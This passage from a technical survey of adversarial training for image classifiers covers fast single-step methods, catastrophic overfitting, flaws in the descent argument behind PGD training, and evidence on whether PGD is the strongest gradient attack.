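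The thresholds also complicate testing. Where a filter returns zero, its gradient is also zero, so PGD has no gradient information about those pixels. This gives reason to doubt the group's report that the network also resisted changes to the image that were large in Euclidean distance.

### "Free" training

PGD training computes the gradients for the weights and the image in separate backward passes, although one pass can produce both. The first widely used shortcut, from Shafahi and colleagues, uses a single pass to update both the weights and the adversarial change to the image, so each update takes about as much computation as one in ordinary training.

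Each backward pass provides only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each repetition adds a step of size ε to the perturbation and clips the result to the ball. The final perturbation is the starting point for the next batch. To keep the total computation constant, the method divides the number of epochs by m. Because the weights change between attack steps, it solves the inner maximisation only loosely.

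This was still enough to match PGD training on CIFAR-10. With m = 8, the network had 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, after 785 minutes of training. A network trained with 7-step PGD had 87.25% clean and 45.53% robust accuracy. Lower values of m gave higher clean accuracy but less robustness, with m = 2 reaching 91.45% clean and 33.41% robust accuracy. Raising m from 8 to 10 lowered both figures slightly.

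The reduction in computation mattered most on ImageNet, where earlier projects had used 53 or 128 graphics processors. Shafahi and colleagues used four processors to train a network with 40% accuracy under PGD attacks in about two days. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it for its robust networks.

### One step from a random start

Free training starts the attack on each batch from a change computed for other images, and there is little reason to expect that to be a good starting point. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that this starting point helped only because it moved the attack away from the original image. They tested this by training on FGSM examples with different starting points and step sizes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

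| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Change from the previous batch | 8 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random point in the ball | 8 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random point in the ball | 10 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random point in the ball | 16 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Adding a random start was enough to make FGSM training work, unless the step was too large. Each pass through the data takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training, because the method needs one backward pass for the attack and another for the weights. On ImageNet at ε = 2, it reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD in 12 hours. Free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3%, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 64.4% compared with 60.9%.

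Wong and colleagues describe their single-step method as being as effective as PGD training, but it was less robust in their own CIFAR-10 results. The same network trained with 7-step PGD and the same general speed-ups reached 50.69% accuracy under attack, 4.6 points more than the best single-step result. PGD training took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for the single-step method.

Most of the reported speed-up came from changes other than the switch from PGD to a single-step method. The single-step method reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, whereas the original code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. But 7-step PGD reached that level in only 17 minutes with a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, so replacing PGD with a single step made training less than three times faster.

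Adversarial training did make networks robust, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues trained networks small enough for an integer-programming solver to calculate their exact robustness. They proved that no perturbation of up to 0.1 could cause a misclassification on 96.8% of test images for the network trained with a single-step attack, and on 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

### Catastrophic overfitting

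The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Single-step training makes a network moderately robust at first, but then the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack declines gradually, and only on the test images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.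 The loss within the ball had been almost linear, as FGSM assumes, but became strongly curved.

The curvature can arise in very simple networks. The same collapse occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

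Random starts raise the ε at which the problem appears but don't remove it. In their experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6 and training with random starts worked up to ε = 9, but at ε = 10 robust accuracy was 0%. Free training and 2-step PGD also failed at larger budgets. The limit varies with the set-up. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that training with random starts already collapsed at ε = 8.

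Researchers disagree about why random starts help. Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts expose the network to changes throughout the ball, whereas FGSM reaches only the corners, where every pixel has moved by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by modifying 10-step PGD training to use only corners. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the standard version, so covering the interior is unnecessary when the attack takes several steps.

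They proposed instead that a random start helps because clipping makes the change shorter on average, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. As evidence, they reduced the FGSM step from 8 to 7 without using a random start. With early stopping, this raised robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% from random starts.

That explanation is also incomplete. De Jorge and colleagues add random noise of up to 2ε, take a full step of ε, and do not clip the result. With ε = 8, a pixel at 100 could move to 116 through noise and then to 124 through the FGSM step, while the earlier method would clip it to 108. These changes are larger on average than those of Wong and colleagues, yet training did not collapse. Keeping the changes small may therefore be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting, but it is not necessary.

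### Remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which involves checking accuracy under PGD on a few training images and ending training when it collapses. This preserves only what the network has learned so far. With early stopping, Wong and colleagues reached 38.86% robust accuracy for plain FGSM training, but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalizes low gradient alignment, which keeps the loss nearly linear inside the ball. It prevented collapse even at ε = 32. But the penalty depends on a gradient, and training must differentiate through that gradient, which makes it about three times slower than FGSM training. N-FGSM, the noise method of de Jorge and colleagues, matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy without this slowdown.

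Many other remedies followed, often tested with different networks and training schedules. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and compared them under the same conditions. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8, averaged over three runs. Weight averaging means testing a running average of the weights from many training steps. NuAT is a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images.

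| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
| Free training | 75.20 | 44.34 | 1,979 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods do surpass the first row, but the second row is the fairer comparison because the benchmark also used weight averaging for the single-step methods. None of them beat the second-row result on CIFAR-10, although NuAT came within 0.4 points of it and took about 40% as long.

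Reliability is a bigger weakness than average accuracy. The three runs of FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points, compared with 0.15 for PGD with weight averaging. NuAT fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, while PGD with weight averaging reached 26.90%.

### Work since 2025

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses the size of the gradient to adapt the norm that shapes the FGSM step, without adding random noise. This takes only about 2% more computation than FGSM training. The method prevented collapse in every configuration tested at ε = 8. However, its best result in an independent benchmark, 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, required a noisy start and an extra term that encourages consistent outputs.

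*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also from 2025, examined what a network loses in a collapse. Its measure of the network's reliance on features shared by several classes dropped sharply, to 2.1, as robust accuracy approached zero. The study treats the loss of these features as a mechanism underlying the collapse, but the two happened together, so the loss could equally be a consequence.

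Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show the curved loss more clearly. They took a network that had collapsed during training at ε = 8 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was low for a step of 2 but high for a step of 6. The network had learned to classify images correctly near the points that the training attack reached, but it still made errors closer to the original image. PGD finds those errors because it takes small steps. *SORA* calls this failure "epsilon overfitting" and recommends varying the size of the training step.

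Their method also provides an early warning by comparing the gradient used to create an adversarial example with the gradient at the finished example. The weight update yields the second gradient with almost no extra computation. In one run, the gradients' agreement began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. SORA shortens the attack step when the gradients disagree and draws a random step size for each pixel value.

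On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest allowed step almost throughout, so adapting the step size made little difference. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.90%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets, so a method that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets.

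In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's current weights and their running average every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout.

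Pan then changed the weights gradually from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. Robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its initial value along this path, but the training loss varied by at most 7.5%. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is nearly flat here, so it does little to push the weights back once they start to drift.

Pan proposes measuring accuracy under PGD on held-out images after each pass through the data, and resetting the weights to their running average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. Resetting does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too, so Pan combined resetting with a single-step method that penalises differences between outputs on original and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this method collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them. With resets, accuracy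 under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, level with PGD training with weight averaging, in roughly half the training time.

The evidence for the resets is weak because they took effect in only one of those four runs. Four runs without a collapse are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The outcome depends heavily on the threshold. With a limit of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one pass later and the run ended at 7.94%. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, slightly above the 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging, but no reset took place, so this result is due to the underlying single-step method.

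Detecting a collapse also requires a sufficiently strong attack. After the collapse in Pan's experiments, the network still had 86% accuracy against 3-step PGD, although 10-step PGD could easily fool it. In one failed run, even the accuracy against 10-step PGD on held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

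## Does each training step reduce the worst-case loss?

When PGD training updates the weights, it treats the adversarial example as an ordinary training image and follows the gradient of the loss there. But the defender wants to lower the worst loss over all allowed changes. For a single image with label y, this is

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ), where g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y)

A small step against the gradient lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found. But it may raise the loss at another allowed perturbation, which then becomes the new worst case. Using this step to reduce the worst-case loss therefore needs a justification.

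### Danskin's theorem

Mądry and colleagues relied on a theorem about the slope of a maximum that John Danskin published in the 1960s. The theorem requires the perturbation set S to be compact, which for an ℓ∞ ball means bounded and including its edge. The loss g must be differentiable in θ for every δ, and its gradient ∇θg must vary continuously with θ and δ.

Let φ′(θ, h) be the rate at which φ changes when the weights start to move in direction h, and let S*(θ) contain every δ that attains the maximum. Danskin's theorem gives

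φ′(θ, h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇θg(θ, δ)

If several changes tie for the worst loss, the one whose loss grows fastest in direction h determines φ's slope in that direction. If there is only one maximiser δ*, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇θg(θ, δ*), so the shortcut is exact.

For a linear classifier with weights (2, −1), the image (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the worst allowed version of the image is (0.4, 0.3). With that point held fixed, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3), or about (−0.151, −0.113). Differentiating the exact worst-case loss gives the same gradient, because the slope of the worst margin w·x − ε‖w‖₁ is (0.5 − 0.1, 0.2 + 0.1) = (0.4, 0.3).

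### The flawed corollary

Corollary A.2 of the 2017 paper goes further than the theorem. It applies to any maximiser δ̄, even if there are others. Let h be the gradient ∇θg(θ, δ̄). The corollary states that if h is not zero, then −h is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along −h lowers φ.

The proof applies Danskin's theorem to the direction h. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the maximum in the formula is at least h · h:

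φ′(θ, h) ≥ ‖h‖² > 0

This is correct, but it establishes only that the worst-case loss rises along h. Where a function is differentiable, rising in one direction implies falling in the opposite one. At a kink, it can rise both ways. For the direction −h, Danskin's theorem gives

φ′(θ, −h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of −h · ∇θg(θ, δ) ≥ −‖h‖²

The slope is at least −‖h‖², so it could still be positive. The direction −h is a descent direction only if h · ∇θg(θ, δ) is positive for every maximiser δ, not just the one used to compute h.

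Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) identified the error and published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher, one of the group, gives a very simple one in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). Let the loss be g(θ, δ) = θδ, where θ is a single weight and δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a worst case. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, so a descent step with any learning rate η > 0 moves θ to −η and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η.

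In the one-weight example, θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped. With a second weight, a step against the gradient at a single worst example can raise the worst-case loss even when another direction would lower it. Let g(θ, δ) = 2δθ₁ + θ₂, whose worst case is 2|θ₁| + θ₂. At θ = (0, 1), the worst case is 1, and every δ again gives this value. The gradient at δ = 1 is (2, 1). A step against this gradient with learning rate 0.1 leads to (−0.2, 0.9), where the worst case is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Lowering θ₂ alone by 0.1 would have reduced the worst case to 0.9.

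The argument works when both players minimise the loss. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies an attacker who minimises one loss by altering both the input and the model. The slope formula then contains a minimum over the tied inputs instead of a maximum, so the gradient h at any one minimiser gives φ′(θ, −h) ≤ −‖h‖², which is the upper bound that the 2017 proof needed.

### How much do ties matter?

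Exact ties with conflicting gradients are rare. Under Danskin's conditions, φ is locally Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded near any given weights. Such a function is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights would almost never hit. Wherever φ is differentiable, all the maximisers must have the same gradient, since otherwise φ would have a kink there. So for almost all weights, the gradient at an exact maximiser is the gradient of the worst-case loss.

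However, training does not choose weights at random, and it can move them toward the kinks. In the |θ| example, suppose θ = 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1. The maximiser is unique, so the gradient is correct, but the step moves θ to −0.09 and raises the worst-case loss from 0.01 to 0.09. The next step returns θ to 0.01, and θ keeps alternating between the two values until the learning rate falls.

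Linear classifiers have the same kinks. When a weight is zero, the attacker can change the matching pixel without affecting the loss, so many attacks tie for the highest loss. Min-max training often sets some weights to zero, much as Lasso does. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses the logistic loss for linear classifiers by splitting the weights into a part along the direction with the largest margin under attack and a part perpendicular to it. The formula for the margin contains an absolute value for every weight that is zero in the best direction, so the kinks remain even as training approaches that direction.

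In deep networks, PGD runs from different random starts reach distinct adversarial examples with similar losses, so there are many near-ties. Cevher presented measurements of this in a talk on the paper by Robey and colleagues. Because the ties are not exact, the corollary's conclusion may still hold at these weights for very small steps. But a step of ordinary size could raise the loss at a competing maximum above the previous worst-case loss. This depends on whether the maxima have conflicting gradients with respect to the weights, which these measurements don't show.

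### A corrected descent direction

Danskin's theorem also indicates how to find a better step. The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients at all the maximisers, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the two-weight example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their shortest average is (0, 1), so the step lowers θ₂ and does not change θ₁. If the shortest average is zero, as in the |θ| example at θ = 0, there is no descent direction.

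Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several adversarial examples for each image and combines their gradients. DDi can use only the examples that its attacks find, so it approximates the full set of maximisers. The additional attacks also require more computation.

They compared DDi with PGD training on CIFAR-10. To meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, the main comparison used smooth activation functions and left out batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the current batch. In this setting, robust accuracy rose faster with DDi early in training, and training was more stable. A further experiment restored the components that the theory does not cover: batch normalisation, momentum, and the ReLU function max(0, z), which most image classifiers apply to each unit's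 output.

PGD training still performed better on networks that combined ReLU with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledged that current theory could not explain why. These networks are the usual choice, so correcting the step did not improve the method people use. Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison because it makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, so the worst change to each image can no longer be found separately. Cevher concludes that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

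DDi can also produce misleading results. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested it on a classifier of film reviews. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters the spelling of words, accuracy was 20.11% with ordinary training and 66.73% with DDi. But the DDi classifier was extremely overconfident, which disrupted the attack's search, much as defensive distillation had disrupted attacks on image classifiers. The researchers divided the logits by a constant chosen to make the probabilities realistic, ran the attack on the adjusted model, and then gave the resulting texts to the original DDi classifier, whose accuracy fell to 22.89%. Under three other attacks, the DDi classifier also came within three percentage points of the ordinary one.

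The same illusion arose in training without adversarial examples. Ordinary training with normalised gradients scored 59.10% under DeepWordBug before this correction and 21.11% after it. This is a reason to test DDi's gains on CIFAR-10 with attacks that account for overconfidence, though it doesn't show that those gains were illusory, since the data, the model and the attacks were different.

### Non-smooth networks and inexact attacks

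Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two other gaps between Danskin's theorem and their networks. The first is that the loss is not continuously differentiable in the weights, because ReLU has a kink at zero and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, also has kinks. They argued that the kinks have measure zero, so training would never encounter them in practice.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a more general version of the theorem for losses that are only locally Lipschitz, in which a set of generalised gradients replaces the single gradient. The attack must still find at least one optimal adversarial example to obtain a member of this set. According to the paper, a suboptimal example can give a zero gradient and stop training.

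A training step can fail to reduce the worst-case loss even with a single ReLU. Let the loss be max(0, θδ), with δ between −1 and 1, and let θ = 1. The worst case is at δ = 1, where the loss and its gradient with respect to θ are both 1. If PGD starts at δ = −0.5, the loss and its gradient with respect to δ are both zero, so δ doesn't change. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero, so the training step leaves θ unchanged and the worst-case loss remains 1. Real networks have many units and PGD starts from random points, so training is unlikely to stop completely in this way.

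The second gap is that PGD finds local maxima at best. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact. Mądry and colleagues proposed restricting the attacker to a smaller set S′ in which the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem then applies to S′, and the step should reduce the worst-case loss within S′.

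The reply is correct if the local maximum is the only maximiser in S′, but it gives little assurance that the worst-case loss over S falls. S′ can change at every step, and lowering the loss inside it may raise the loss elsewhere in S. If S′ shrinks to the single point that the attack found, the claim is only that a small gradient step lowers the loss on the example used to compute the gradient. FGSM training also has that property, but it gave the CIFAR-10 network no protection against PGD.

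Mądry and colleagues relied mainly on experiments to study whether training reduces the worst-case loss. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the learning rate. This is good evidence of progress over thousands of steps, but it doesn't show that each step reduced the worst-case loss. The curves also include only the loss that PGD could find, so the stronger attacks used in testing are a better check.

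### What convergence theory proves

Training can succeed even if some steps raise the worst-case loss. If g is convex in the weights, then φ is convex too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of φ, meaning the slope of a line or plane that touches φ at the current weights and never lies above it. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the minimum, even when φ briefly rises. The method converges if the steps decrease suitably.

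Ribeiro and colleagues used the convexity of linear models to build faster solvers for large problems. The solvers use repeated ridge regressions for regression and a form of projected gradient descent for classification.

Even for a linear classifier, the type of update can affect how many rounds adversarial training needs. Papailiopoulos and co-authors (2019) studied data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Fully retraining on the accumulated adversarial examples in every round may take exponentially many rounds to reach a large margin, whereas a polynomial number is enough with gradient updates. Gradient methods without adversarial examples may also need exponentially many.

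Full retraining can also fail to converge when the defender considers only the latest attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier and a simple model of robust and non-robust features, even though the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier there is robust. The θδ example behaves similarly if θ must stay between −1 and 1. When the attacker plays δ = 1, the defender's best reply is θ = −1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1 and the defender to θ = 1, and the cycle repeats forever without reaching the equilibrium at zero.

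For deep networks, φ is not convex, but if g is smooth, any kinks in φ point downwards, like the one in |θ|. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) uses this property to show that gradient steps at near-exact maximisers eventually get close to a point where φ is almost stationary. The result holds even if maximisers tie or some steps don't reduce φ. However, it requires a smooth loss and an attack that nearly solves the inner problem, and the worst-case loss may still be high at the stationary point.

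In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured how well an attack had converged by the largest further increase in the loss that a linear approximation predicts within the ball. This measure is zero when the attack reaches a stationary point. They proved that training approaches a stationary point of the robust loss, up to an error that depends on the quality of the attack. But the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the image throughout the ball, which guarantees a single maximiser.

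ReLU networks violate that assumption. Within each of their linear regions, the logits are linear in the image and cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss is convex in the image, whereas the proof requires it to be concave.

Gao, Cai and colleagues avoided assuming concavity by studying extremely wide networks in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019). The weights of these networks barely move from their random starting values during training, so the outputs depend almost linearly on the weights. With a suitable initialisation and enough width, training reaches a small loss against the attack used in the inner loop. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues reduced the required width from exponential to polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks, given well-separated training data, in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020).

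Both results concern training error, and neither analyses whether the attack converges. The theorem would therefore also hold for a weak attack, but its guarantee would cover only that attack. Networks trained in practice are also much narrower than the theorems require, and their weights move far from their initial values.

Other work explains why the outer problem is harder than ordinary training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that gradients are larger and more variable in adversarial training, which slows down gradient descent with momentum, the usual method. It proposes limiting how much each image contributes to the average gradient of its batch. In *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training*, Cheng and colleagues derived an approximation for a multi-step attack in a simple setting and found that the attack exponentially increases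 the influence of images with large gradients. The attack also strengthens the effect of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights, which makes the weights more likely to oscillate.

*AT-Field* (2026) proves that training samples in different batches can form a game with no potential function, meaning that no single quantity falls every time an update reduces the loss on one batch. Gradient descent can then cycle, and even the training loss may not converge.

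### Hardness of general min-max problems

If both players take small gradient steps at the same time, they may move away from a solution. In the unconstrained θδ game, the defender moves from θ to θ − ηδ and the attacker from δ to δ + ηθ. Each step multiplies θ² + δ² by 1 + η², so the players spiral outwards from the equilibrium at zero. PGD training avoids this pattern by running a new attack against fixed weights before each update. "Free" training is closer to this pattern because it updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time.

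No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) shows that when the loss is neither convex for the defender nor concave for the attacker, even finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The paper also proves that an algorithm that can only query the loss and its gradient may need exponentially many queries. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds an approximately stationary point of a smooth function in a polynomial number of steps.

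The theorem does not directly cover PGD training because it allows constraints that link the two players' choices, whereas in adversarial training the attacker's budget does not depend on the weights. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show whether the losses of image classifiers are among the hard cases.

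## Is PGD the strongest attack that uses gradients?

PGD training works only as well as PGD's search for the worst change to each image. Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. They conjectured that such an attack "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD".

The conjecture is about the loss that different attacks reach on a given network. The group concluded from it that a network trained on PGD examples will resist all first-order attacks. Their evidence came from ordinary and PGD-trained networks, so it doesn't support the broader claim that any defence that withstands PGD is sound. That claim is false. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a network that had 89% accuracy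 under one version of PGD but 0% under another attack.

### The experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points in the ℓ∞ ball around individual test images. In plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10. For five images from each dataset, they then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on both an ordinary and a PGD-trained network. The final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers and were much lower on the PGD-trained network.

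The runs did not all end at the same maximum. Their endpoints were about as far apart, in Euclidean distance, as two random points in the ball. On MNIST, the expected distance between random points is about 0.3 × √(2 × 784/3), or 6.9, ignoring the limits on brightness, while opposite corners of the ball are 16.8 apart. The angles between the maxima were close to 90°, as expected for random directions. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the changes to the image pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that followed that gradient in a straight line could not have found them.

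The group likened this to the common belief that ordinary training succeeds because the many local minima of the loss have similar values. If the local maxima in the ball are also about equally high, an attacker gains little by searching for a better one.

The 2017 paper also tested whether PGD-trained networks resist other attacks, but its white-box attacks were closely related, and the multi-step ones all used the same search procedure. The attacks were FGSM, standard PGD, PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class, and PGD with a loss function from Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The choice of loss made little difference. On MNIST, with 40 steps from one start, accuracy was 0.5 points lower under the targeted version than under standard PGD, and 0.8 points higher with the Carlini and Wagner loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was one point higher after 30 steps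 with that loss than after 20 steps of standard PGD.

### What a sample of five images can show

For each image studied, 100,000 runs are strong evidence that PGD rarely reaches a much higher maximum from a random start. If more than about 0.003% of random starting points led to one, there would be at least a 95% chance that one of the runs had found it. The runs are weaker evidence about attacks that choose their starting points or their path differently, because those attacks can reach regions that PGD almost never enters from a random start. Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated maxima with much larger losses might exist, and claimed only that first-order methods would have difficulty finding them.

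Five images are too few to represent a test set of 10,000, though. Even if the group had picked them at random and none had a hidden maximum, up to 45% of the test images could still have one, at the 95% confidence level. Later attacks fooled a CIFAR-10 network on about 3% more of the test images than a single PGD run did, and a random sample of five would include none of those images 86% of the time.

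Points with similar losses can also differ in whether the model misclassifies them. With two classes, maxima with losses of 0.68 and 0.70 would look almost identical in a histogram, but only the second is above the 0.693 threshold for an error. With more classes, the point with the highest cross-entropy may not be misclassified, as the surrogate-loss example showed. The conjecture about losses could therefore be true even if PGD missed many adversarial examples.

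The comparison with cryptography doesn't establish that PGD is the strongest attack that uses gradients. Cryptography limits an attacker's computing time but allows any algorithm that runs within it, including those not yet invented, whereas the first-order definition limits the information an attack may use. Mądry and colleagues defended that definition on the practical grounds that first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning. That is a good reason to expect attackers to use gradients, but it doesn't show that PGD makes the best use of them.

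### The public challenges

In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) opened a public challenge on MNIST. They published the training code and the design of a PGD-trained network but kept its weights secret, so at first only transfer attacks were possible. The best of these used AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate the adversarial changes, and reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The group released the weights in October and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks in November. The table shows some of the entries, all with ε = 0.3.

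| Attack on the MNIST network | Date | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | November 2017 | 92.52 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62 |
| Gradient attack on the best-chosen wrong class | May 2018 | 88.85 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79 |
| Interval Attacks | February 2019 | 88.42 |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36 |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25 |
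| PGD with diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13 |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00 |

AdvGAN, without access to the weights, came within a quarter of a point of a single PGD run with full access, which suggests that one run is a weak test on MNIST. Adding restarts to PGD lowered accuracy by another 2.90 points. All the new attacks of the next four years together lowered it by 1.62 points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images. The group stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

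Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) opened a second challenge in July 2017, using a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8. The best transfer attack was one of the group's own starting entries, which used PGD examples computed on a public network trained in the same way. It left 63.39% accuracy. After the group released the weights in December, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%. In August 2018, Tianhang Zheng submitted the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which reached 44.71%. Three days later he added 20-step PGD with ten restarts, which reached 45.21%. Plain restarts therefore account for 1.83 of the 2.33 points between the first 20-step PGD entry and the new attack.

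### Why a PGD run can stop too early

PGD with a fixed step size can level off below a maximum of the loss. The loss of a ReLU network is convex within each linear region, so its isolated peaks lie at the boundaries between regions or at the edge of the perturbation set. PGD handles peaks at the edge well because the projection holds a pixel at its limit. At a boundary between regions, PGD tends to step back and forth across the peak.

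Suppose the loss depends on one pixel's change δ as 1 − |δ − 1|, which peaks at δ = 1, and ε is 8. From δ = 0, a step of 2 moves to δ = 2. The slope there is negative, so the next step returns to 0. PGD keeps alternating between these two points, where the loss is 0, and never reaches the peak, where the loss is 1. A step of 1 would reach it immediately. But if the step is small from the start, the attack explores little of the ball.

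Cross-entropy can also direct the attack towards an incorrect class that it can't reach within the perturbation budget, even when it could reach another. The gradient of the loss combines the gradients of all the incorrect classes' logits, each weighted by the probability that the network gives that class at the current point, so the attack tends to move towards the classes that are most probable there.

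For example, suppose the correct class has a constant logit of 0 and δ lies between −1 and 1. Wrong class A has the logit −1 + 0.9δ, and wrong class B has −2 − 2.2δ. At δ = 0, class A is more likely than B, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is slightly positive. PGD starting there moves to δ = 1, where A's logit is −0.1 and the network still classifies the input correctly. At δ = −1, B's logit is 0.2, so the network is wrong, and the loss is 0.86 compared with 0.65 at δ = 1. A uniformly random start has a 48% chance of leading to the error, because it must fall below about −0.03. A few random restarts will probably find the error here, but in an image with thousands of pixel values the useful starting points may be much rarer.

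### Attacks that search differently

Later gradient attacks mostly keep PGD's basic step but change its objective or its starting point. MultiTargeted, which Sven Gowal submitted to the MNIST challenge, and the later BETA attack both run a separate search for each wrong class. In the example above, the search for class B would go directly to δ = −1.

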